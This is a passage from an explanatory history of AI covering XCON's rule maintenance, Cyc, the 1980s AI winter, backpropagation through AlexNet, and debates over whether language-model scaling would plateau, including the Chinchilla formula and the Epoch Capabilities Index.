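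Once DEC had XCON's rules, it had to keep changing them. Stephen Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 and Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's maintenance group, mostly engineers with no background in AI, needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over XCON. The company later trained people for this work with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

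The number of rules kept growing. The first three counts below come from McDermott, the next two from Polit, and the last from *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Auckland.

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 |
| September 1979 | About 750 |
| June 1980 | 772 |
| When DEC took over maintenance | About 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
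| September 1988 | 10,129 |

Besides adding new rules to XCON, DEC had to update existing ones as they went out of date. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. At that rate, a system of 6,000 rules would need 2,400 to 3,000 changes a year, or about ten every working day.

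Each change could affect other rules. One XCON rule, printed in English in the Auckland notes, puts a particular type of disk drive into a cabinet and has 14 conditions. One condition excludes five models of computer, and another excludes a single type of cabinet. A third serves only to delay the rule until XCON has dealt with other drives, so anyone who altered the rules for those drives had to know that this one depended on them. McDermott found it straightforward to add rules in 1979, when there were a few hundred, but by the late 1980s DEC had to divide them into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

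In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) associated the programming style of early systems such as Dendral with small bodies of knowledge that seldom change. XCON's body of knowledge had grown large and now changed often. More rules about disk drives could not help it with anything else. Its rules recorded which cable fitted which drive, but not what a cable is for, so it could not work out an answer for a part that nobody had described.

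### Cyc and the universal encyclopedia

Douglas Lenat proposed to write down the everyday knowledge that specialists' rules left out. Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of such a universal encyclopedia in 1960. Lenat's project, Cyc, took its name from "encyclopedia". He estimated that the work would take about 2,000 person-years, but he expected the finished program to know enough to learn everything else from books and newspapers.

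The money came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies. Haigh writes that Lenat had 400 researchers and more than $500 million, starting in 1983. These numbers look too high for Cyc alone and may describe the whole consortium, since 400 people would have completed 2,000 person-years of work in five years.

Cyc never reached the point where it could educate itself. Haigh suggests that this was partly because nobody could make such a large body of knowledge consistent. For example, "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires" both belong in a store of common knowledge, but they contradict each other, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Someone has to mark the first statement as true only in fiction, and millions of other statements need similar care. MCC was falling apart by 1994, and Cyc moved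 to a private company that went on developing and licensing it. Cyc has grown to about 30 million rules.

Cyc is the most thorough test anyone has made of the idea that hand-written knowledge would eventually be enough, and after decades of work it had not succeeded. This doesn't prove that the encyclopedia was impossible, because a larger or better-organised effort might have gone further.

### The money

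In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a successful campaign to present it as a threat to the United States. He warned that Japan could overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain started the Alvey programme, and Europe started ESPRIT.

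In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. By 1985 the agency had spent $100 million on 92 projects, and it spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA assumed that AI was held back mainly by computing power, and that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster. Meanwhile, DEC was learning that it cost more to employ people to maintain the rules than to buy computing power.

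Private money followed. Many AI programs used the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, and two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert system company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three and John McDermott one. A 1985 forecast put the AI market at $55 million in 1981 and $4.2 billion in 1990, with AI computers making up more than a third of the 1990 total.

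The products were sometimes simpler than their publicity suggested. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who helped one of these companies raise money, describes the standard demonstration of a well-known IntelliCorp product. It was a screen of dials showing live data, much like the dashboards that business software now routinely includes.

### "The Dark Ages of AI", 1984

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed what would happen if the boom ended badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, who later defended Deep Blue in the *New York Times*, chaired the panel. John McDermott, who built XCON, was also on it.

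Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among experienced researchers and sketched a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation project would make no progress, every start-up would fail and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", so the phrase was already in circulation.

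Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought large companies were the main danger because they were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials and research funding would suffer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among computer makers and expert system companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that success was simply a matter of running 30,000 rules instead of a few hundred; Cyc now has 30 million.

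John McDermott doubted that there would be a backlash. He argued that disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and carry on. Someone in the audience could not think of any successful expert systems in everyday use besides McDermott's, and asked for examples. McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much companies used them or how much money they saved.

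### The collapse

The market for Lisp computers collapsed in 1987, once cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs well enough. That year Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, made deep cuts in AI research, and the agency turned towards high-performance numerical computing. It abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of the year. Haigh notes that the reduction was partly due to wider budget cuts under President Reagan, not only to the failures of AI projects.

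Companies that had bought expert system software to replace experts found that they had to hire specialists to maintain it. The boom had made these specialists scarce and pushed up their wages. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which university-linked start-ups were also selling in those years. Databases also began with bold and disputed claims, yet they became standard in business, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful companies. Hype alone therefore cannot explain why expert systems did so much worse. The better explanation is that most customers struggled to build the skills to use them.

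By the early 1990s much of the worst case from 1984 had come about, though in a milder form.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA cut AI funding and dropped the vehicle in 1987, but work on speech recognition went well |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 without commercial success, but the government did not abandon computing |
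| Every start-up fails | Many failed or reorganised |
| All large companies lose interest | Many reduced or ended their AI work, but DEC and AT&T continued |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to win |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many avoided the term "AI" |

Drew McDermott described the winter accurately on the panel, but he said that he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely, so the panel was not a successful forecast. The transcript is good evidence that insiders saw the danger three years before the collapse but could not judge how close it was.

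The winter was also uneven across countries. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the large collection of English-language books he uses, mentions of artificial intelligence kept falling until 2010, when they were less than a third as common as at their peak. Mentions of "expert system" declined even faster.

### What survived

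Many companies kept using if-then rules but stopped calling them expert systems. Business-rules software does much the same job today. A bank's software might, for instance, send a loan application to a member of staff if the applicant has been employed for less than a year. Some people say the industry's disappearance proves that expert systems failed. Others say expert systems succeeded and became too ordinary to need a special name, which is an example of the AI effect. Both views fit the facts. The technique proved useful for decisions that people can spell out, but hardly anyone now expects it to lead to general intelligence.

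It is hard to say how many expert systems worked. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for systems in real use and found few, although organisations had been building prototypes since the early 1980s. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, but 97% of its sources date from 1986 or later, which may explain much of the difference. Published reports are also a poor guide to failure, because companies seldom write articles about systems they have abandoned.

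For *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), T. Grandon Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and tracked down many of them by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The market as a whole had turned out to be about a tenth the size of a $4 billion forecast.

Gill found that most of the abandoned systems were dropped for managerial reasons, not because they had missed their technical or economic goals. Users had not accepted them, developers had left, the organisation's priorities had shifted, or the move from development to maintenance had gone badly. This counts against the view that expert systems were abandoned because they could not do the work. However, some of these managerial problems arise because people have to write the knowledge by hand. If the only two people who understand a company's rules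 leave, the system may still be accurate that day, but nobody can update it when the products change. A survival rate of one third is also difficult to judge without knowing how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still in use five years later.

The approach kept improving after the funding ended. Wright and colleagues built a system at AT&T for configuring telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's products. They described the equipment in a language that automatically checked new entries for contradictions, which caught many errors before they reached a customer. Preparing an order for the factory had taken seven to fourteen days by hand. The system could do it at the push of a button, though people still had to write the product descriptions.

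Expert systems had reached a limit of resources, specifically skilled labour, which unlike computing did not become cheaper every year. They did not share the perceptron's limit on what it could represent, because if-then rules can in principle carry out any computation. Better languages reduced the work each rule required, but neither they nor Cyc removed the need for people to supply the knowledge and keep it current. AI got past this ceiling only when researchers turned to programs that learned from examples, including the neural networks that a smaller group had been developing during the same years.

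## Backpropagation networks from 1986 to 2012

While companies were paying people to write rules, a small number of psychologists, physicists and engineers kept working on networks that learned from examples. In 1986 they gained a practical way to train hidden layers, which Widrow's and Rosen's groups had failed to find in the 1960s. The method, backpropagation, did well on small tasks and soon had commercial uses, but for most of the next 25 years researchers struggled to train deep networks, which have several hidden layers. In 2012 a deep network trained by essentially the same method won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

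### Dividing the blame

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. A simple example is a network with one input, two hidden units (h₁ and h₂), one output unit and four weights. It has no biases, to keep the arithmetic short. Each unit uses the sigmoid function, whose slope is the unit's output times one minus that output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the right answer is 0. In the forward pass the network works out its answer:

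- h₁ has a weight of 1, so its total is 1 and its output is 0.731.
- h₂ has a weight of −1, so its total is −1 and its output is 0.269.
- The output unit gives h₁ a weight of 2 and h₂ a weight of −1. Its total is 2 × 0.731 − 0.269 = 1.193, and its output is 0.767.

The error is therefore 0.767. The backward pass starts from this number and works towards the input:

1. The output unit's blame is the error times the slope of its curve, or 0.767 × (0.767 × 0.233) = 0.137.
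2. Each hidden unit's blame is the output unit's blame, times the weight that connects them, times the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. For h₁ this is 0.137 × 2 × 0.197 = 0.054, and for h₂ it is 0.137 × (−1) × 0.197 = −0.027.
3. Each weight's blame is the blame of the unit it leads to, times the signal that passed through it.

With a step size of 1, the training procedure subtracts each weight's blame from the weight.

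| Weight | Calculation | Blame | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to output | 0.137 × 0.731 | 0.100 | 2 | 1.900 |
| h₂ to output | 0.137 × 0.269 | 0.037 | −1 | −1.037 |
| Input to h₁ | 0.054 × 1 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.946 |
| Input to h₂ | −0.027 × 1 | −0.027 | −1 | −0.973 |

The blame for h₂ is negative because a stronger signal from h₂ would have lowered the output towards the target. After the four changes, the output falls from 0.767 to 0.747. In a larger network, the blame for a hidden unit that feeds several others is the sum of the blame passed back from each of them.

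Backpropagation computes how the error changes with each weight in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Estimating the same values by changing one weight at a time and measuring the error would take a million forward passes per correction in a network with a million weights. Backpropagation needs smooth units, because a threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so no error signal would pass back through it.

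### Earlier inventors

Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, but he had no theory of how a network trained this way would perform. Control engineers were using closely related mathematics by the 1960s. In the early 1970s, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a version suited to neural networks. He told Olazaran that his thesis committee sent him to consult someone reputable, and that he chose Minsky, who was not interested. Minsky remembered the idea when Olazaran interviewed him and called it "certainly trivial". Werbos ended up applying the method to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France developed similar methods around 1985.

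*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the version of backpropagation that spread. It appeared in *Nature* and came from an established research group, whereas Werbos had worked almost alone. The paper also showed what hidden units could learn. In one experiment, a network was given facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, such as who was whose aunt. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and then answered the other four correctly. One hidden unit learned to separate the English people from the Italians, another recorded a person's generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family, although none of these categories was in the data. Four test questions are too few to measure accuracy, but the hidden units had clearly learned useful features, which the Mark I's randomly wired association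 units could not do.

Minsky told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Papert told him that the 1986 experiments were tiny and that anybody could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. Papert's view fits the numbers better. For problems that small, researchers had lacked a method more than they had lacked computing power. In one experiment, a network with four hidden units learned the parity of four inputs in 45,200 trials. It had about 25 adjustable numbers, so the whole run took roughly ten million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of 1970 could have done in minutes.

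### Early successes

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk learned to read English aloud. It took seven letters at a time as input and predicted the sound of the middle one. After training on 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds right on those words and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, was better. Supporters of neural networks pointed out that NETtalk had taken a summer to build and DECtalk about fifteen years, although DECtalk's designer replied that the comparable part of DECtalk had taken only three years.

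The most useful early application was at Bell Labs, where LeCun and his colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits from postal codes. A convolutional network applies a small set of weights (25 for a patch five pixels square) across the whole image to detect the same feature everywhere. In an ordinary network, each hidden unit has its own weights for every part of the image. A convolutional network that learns to detect a curved stroke in one corner can therefore detect it in any other, which Rosenblatt's simplest perceptrons could not do. Sharing weights also leaves fewer of them to learn. The network that LeCun's team described in 1989 had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers.

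The manufacturer NCR put the Bell Labs technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. Two years later LeCun and his colleagues reported that the system was reading several million cheques a day.

The field grew quickly at first. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and its successor in 1986 had 160. The first large conference, in June 1987, drew 1,500, and the next year's drew 2,200. Widrow, who had given up on neural networks in the 1960s, had to raise his hand and introduce himself at the 1986 meeting because nobody recognised him. This boom came just as the market for expert systems was collapsing, so the AI winter did not at first extend to neural networks.

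A study for DARPA proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Fields, its deputy director of research, called even this a gamble. He explained that small networks had produced small results on small problems, and that the theory was not good enough to support the hope that large networks would produce large results on large problems.

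### The 1988 epilogue

Minsky and Papert thought the hope was misplaced. In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they argued that backpropagation was just an efficient way to do hill-climbing, a method researchers had known since the early days of computing. A hill-climbing program repeatedly takes whatever small step improves its score, so it can get stuck on a minor peak, where every small step makes things worse even though a much higher peak exists elsewhere. Researchers who describe the task as minimizing error call this a local minimum. Minsky and Papert wrote that hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems but had almost always become impractical on larger and more complex ones.

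Minsky and Papert supported this with the experiments from 1986. One network took 45,200 trials to learn the parity of four inputs, and they said nobody could tell whether that was a good or bad result without knowing why the network needed so many. In an essay reprinted by The Daily Papert, Papert raised the same question about a network that took 2,232 trials to learn exclusive-or, which has only four cases. Minsky and Papert also predicted that networks with more layers would be no better than perceptrons at recognising whether a figure is connected.

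Rumelhart and colleagues accepted that a network could get stuck during training, but reported that it very rarely settled on a solution much worse than the best one. They saw this happen only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections let the weights move in new directions and so get around the obstacle.

Rumelhart's side had the better evidence on this point, although it came from small experiments, and later practice with far larger networks confirmed it. Minsky and Papert were right that nobody had shown which problems backpropagation could solve efficiently, and right to distrust the claim that it succeeded "in virtually every case". But they had no theorem about large networks either, and were extrapolating from older hill-climbing programs. Minsky conceded to Olazaran that in the 1960s an efficient method meant a few thousand trials, whereas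 a million was now "not so bad".

### The vanishing gradient

Large networks ran into trouble mainly because the blame tended to shrink as it passed back through the layers, rather than for the reason given in the epilogue. Each step back through a layer multiplies the blame by a weight and by the slope of a sigmoid, which peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5. In the worked example, the blame fell from 0.137 at the output unit to 0.054 at h₁, and it would have fallen further if the weight had been smaller than 2.

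The table shows what fraction of the blame remains after passing back through several layers of a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1. The fraction is given first for the steepest possible slope and then for a slope of 0.1, which a sigmoid has when its output is about 0.89.

| Layers | Slope of 0.25 | Slope of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.00001 |
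| 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000000001 |

Even in the best case, less than a millionth of the blame is left after ten layers. This is called the vanishing gradient, where the gradient is the full list of blames. The last layers learn at a normal speed, while the first hardly change from their random starting values. In effect, the network becomes Rosenblatt's machine, with random features feeding into trained weights at the end.

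Larger weights do not easily solve this problem, because they can also reduce the slope. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but with an input of 1 it gives the unit a total of 4, where the slope is only 0.018. Weight times slope is then about 0.07. If weight times slope is more than 1, the blame grows at each layer instead. At 1.5 per layer, it is about 58 times larger after ten layers, and training becomes unstable.

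Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in his 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis in 1994. Both analyses covered recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own outputs back in. Each step counts as a layer, so a fifty-word sentence makes a network fifty layers deep. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a recurrent design with a path along which the error signal did not shrink. Designers of image networks mostly coped with the problem by using few layers.

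### Small datasets and a rival with guarantees

Deep networks also lacked training examples and computing power. LeCun's 1989 network learned from about 7,000 digits. The standard digit collection of the 1990s had 60,000, but labelled photographs were much scarcer. A network with millions of weights can memorise a few thousand images and learn little that applies to others.

In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Labs, published the standard form of the support vector machine, an attractive alternative to backpropagation for datasets of this size. Rosenblatt's rule stops at any boundary that separates two groups of examples, but a support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The calculation has one best answer, and the program is certain to reach it. Vapnik's theory also put a limit on the method's error on new data. Backpropagation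 had neither guarantee. Both methods got roughly 1% of answers wrong on the 60,000 digits, so researchers in the late 1990s had good reason to prefer support vector machines for their guarantees.

Its weakness was that the designer chose in advance how to measure the similarity of two examples, so the machine did not learn its own features. In its usual form, it might also have to compare every pair of examples, which is 1.8 billion pairs for 60,000 images and 720 billion for 1.2 million.

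### Out of fashion

Several signs suggest how far neural networks fell out of favour. The first edition of the leading AI textbook, published in 1995, gave them one chapter out of 27. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in a 2003 paper that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference had found that in 2000 a paper was less likely to be accepted if its title contained "neural networks", and more likely if it contained "support vector machines". The conference had been founded largely for neural networks. Bottou (2017), in his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, writes that the research "died again" and came back two decades later as deep learning.

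The cheque readers stayed in use, and groups led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Lugano continued their work, so "died" is too strong. Counts of papers or grants would be better evidence than any of these signs. But the remark about titles is still informative, because it concerns machine-learning specialists, who knew the methods well and did not need to avoid the label to please funders.

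### What changed by 2012

Some of the changes were in how people trained networks. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues showed that they could train a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, then use backpropagation to adjust the whole network. Researchers soon found simpler ways to train deep networks.

One remedy was to choose the starting weights more carefully. They must be random, because two hidden units that begin with identical weights receive identical error signals and remain copies of each other. Their size also matters. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, each of size 1. If its weights are random with a typical size of 1, its total will typically be about 10, since positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The slope of a sigmoid at 10 is 0.00005. If the weights are a tenth as large, the total is about 1 and the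 slope is 0.2. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Bengio published a rule for setting the size of the starting weights that also took account of the error signals travelling backwards.

Another remedy was to replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear function, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so with weights of 1 the error signal passes back through ten active units undiminished. Fukushima had used this function in 1969.

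The other changes were in resources. Graphics processors, the chips that draw images for video games, do many multiplications at once and were cheap because gamers bought them in large numbers. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano used one to train a network with five hidden layers on handwritten digits, adding distorted copies as extra examples. They used ordinary backpropagation and the older S-shaped curve, and the network got 0.35% of its answers wrong, a record low at the time. Haigh cites an account of a 2009 speech recognition project at Microsoft, in which Hinton and two students took a few months to match a system the company had worked on for over a decade.

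The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs organised by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Her team gathered images from the internet and paid online workers to check what was in them. People still had to supply knowledge, as they had for expert systems, but anyone who could recognise an object such as a goldfish could do the work. The labels also did not go out of date when a company changed its products, as an expert system's rules could. The annual ImageNet contest used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

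### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million trainable weights in eight layers and used rectified linear units. The network was too big for one Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card, which had three gigabytes of memory, so they split it across two. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

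Programs in the contest could make five guesses for each image, and an answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winners in 2010 and 2011, which relied on features designed by people, had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, so AlexNet improved on the previous record by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 the year before. The 15.3% result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

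Krizhevsky and his colleagues reported that, in a smaller network, rectified linear units reached a given training error six times faster than units with an older S-shaped curve. Removing any one of the middle layers made AlexNet noticeably worse, so the depth was useful. They expected results to improve further with just faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

### Limits of training and limits of resources

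| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What removed it |
|---|---|---|
| No way to assign blame to hidden units | Training | Smooth units and backpropagation |
| Vanishing gradient | Training | Better starting weights and rectified linear units |
| Too few labelled images | Resources | ImageNet |
| Computers too slow | Resources | Graphics processors |

None of these was a limit of representation, because a network with hidden layers could always have represented the tasks. The other two kinds of limit overlap more than the table suggests. Cireşan's network trained successfully with an older activation function because his team had enough computing power to wait for it. If AlexNet had learned six times more slowly, it would have needed about a month instead of a week, which was still feasible. So for networks of moderate depth, the vanishing gradient was partly a problem of computing power. Much deeper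 networks needed another advance in training. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on its training examples, and solved the problem by adding connections that skip layers.

Computing power mattered more for AlexNet itself. Training took about 0.7 billion multiplications per image in the forward pass and roughly twice that in the backward pass, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ over 90 rounds of 1.2 million images. A good workstation in 1989 could do around a million multiplications a second, so it would have needed some 7,000 years, far too long for better activation functions or starting weights to make up the difference.

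Researchers in the 1990s had some ways to tell the obstacles apart. A network that fails on its own training examples has a problem with representation or training, whereas one that does well on them but badly on new cases probably needs more data. NETtalk's accuracy fell from 95% on its training text to 78% on new text, which pointed to a shortage of data. Researchers could also measure the error signal reaching the first layer and see that it was close to zero, for reasons Hochreiter had explained in 1991.

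Theory was less help. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding the right weights for a network of just three threshold units is NP-complete. Their result concerns the hardest possible sets of examples, so it did not rule out training on a large scale, and real images and speech turned out to be much easier. Papert recalled in his 1988 essay that he and Minsky had sometimes needed years to prove or refute a single hunch about what even one-layer perceptrons could do.

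A well-informed sceptic in 1995 could therefore have named each obstacle correctly. But nobody could find out whether removing them would be enough, because the only real test was to train a large network on a large dataset, and the computers and images this required did not yet exist. The sceptic's doubts and the DARPA official's gamble were both based on the same small experiments.

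## Forecasts that language models would stop improving, 2018–2026

After AlexNet, developers kept improving neural networks by making them larger and training them on more data, first images and then text. By 2018 critics were predicting that this would soon stop working. Some thought the money or the training data would run out, while others thought the method lacked something that more money and data could not supply. The argument about money and data is the easiest to judge, because researchers have measured how a language model's error falls as the model grows.

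### The Chinchilla formula

A language model's loss measures its error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token (piece of text), averaged over a test document. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. At one tenth, it would be 2.30.

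In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models get larger. Such regularities became known as scaling laws. Two years later a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, summarised the results in one formula:

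L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. The team's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

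Halving the part due to model size requires doubling N^0.34, which takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the part due to data takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as much text. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so halving both parts takes about 91 times as much computing.

The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, and only about 1.81 with 91 times the computing. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token would rise from 14% to 16%. Another 91-fold increase would bring half that improvement. If the supply of text ran out at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 1.85. Anyone who measured progress by these numbers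 would expect a plateau.

The formula summarises one way of building models, and its constants are uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to the published data in 2024, they got a larger exponent for data, which would cut the 91-fold increase to about 49-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the loss of large training runs poorly from smaller ones, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between them grows.

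Chinchilla is an example of progress that a fixed formula leaves out. It used the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Developers who had followed the old advice could therefore improve their models without buying more computers.

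### Loss and useful tasks

A small fall in loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do, for example on a task of 100 steps where any mistake ruins the result.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

Each halving of the error rate removes fewer mistakes than the last, yet together the halvings take the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Real tasks tolerate more errors, because a model can often notice a mistake and go back. Loss also differs from an error rate per step, because it averages over every token in the test text, including many that are easy or unimportant. A model might improve its loss by learning to predict commas or by learning to find the one step on which a proof depends.

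The formula does not show whether useful abilities will level off or keep arriving. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

In *Deep Learning* (January 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its weakness at open-ended reasoning and the difficulty of trusting its answers. He suggested that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and that general intelligence would require combining it with other techniques, including symbolic ones.

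He was right about the data. A person who read for eight hours a day would need more than 20,000 years to get through Chinchilla's training text. The need for data did not stop progress, because the internet supplied the text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and deep learning came to advance fastest in language. The criticism that the answers are hard to trust has held up much better.

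Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted a winter as well as a ceiling. In a May 2018 blog post, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*, he cited OpenAI figures showing that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet. Results had improved far less. He also expected self-driving cars, which had just been involved in a fatal accident in Arizona, to disappoint investors. Some did, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but total spending on AI was far higher five years after the post. Piekniewski was right about diminishing returns, since the Chinchilla formula also implies that each improvement takes many times more computing than the last. But he wrongly assumed that developers would be unable or unwilling to pay for it.

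In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson and colleagues warned that the growing need for computing power would soon hold back a range of applications and make important milestones impossible "if current trajectories hold". In a 2021 article, they estimated that halving the error rate in image recognition took more than 500 times as much computing. At that rate, cutting the error on ImageNet from about 11.5% to 5% would cost $100 billion.

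Nobody ran that experiment. The best published error on ImageNet was still around 9% in 2022. By then researchers had found mistakes in roughly 6% of the labels used for testing, so an error of 5% may have been out of reach at any price. Thompson and his colleagues had also predicted that rising costs would push developers towards more efficient methods, and this is much of what happened. Their forecast was the most careful of the early ones because they stated the condition it depended on.

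In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that loss was a poor measure of genuine comprehension, which mattered most. The second point is sound, as the example of the commas shows, but the title has proved a poor forecast. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up from GPT-3's 43.9%.

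### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on MMLU leveled off after GPT-4 because they were already near the test's practical maximum. GPT-4o got 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

To follow progress over longer periods, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A statistical procedure then finds the values that best fit all the known results, using

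expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have never taken the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores have no maximum.

On an imaginary test with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 on the index would have an expected score of 50%. Models at 160, 170 and 180 would have expected scores of 73%, 88% and 95%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the gains on the test shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7. Someone who looked only at that test would conclude that progress was slowing.

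| Release | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

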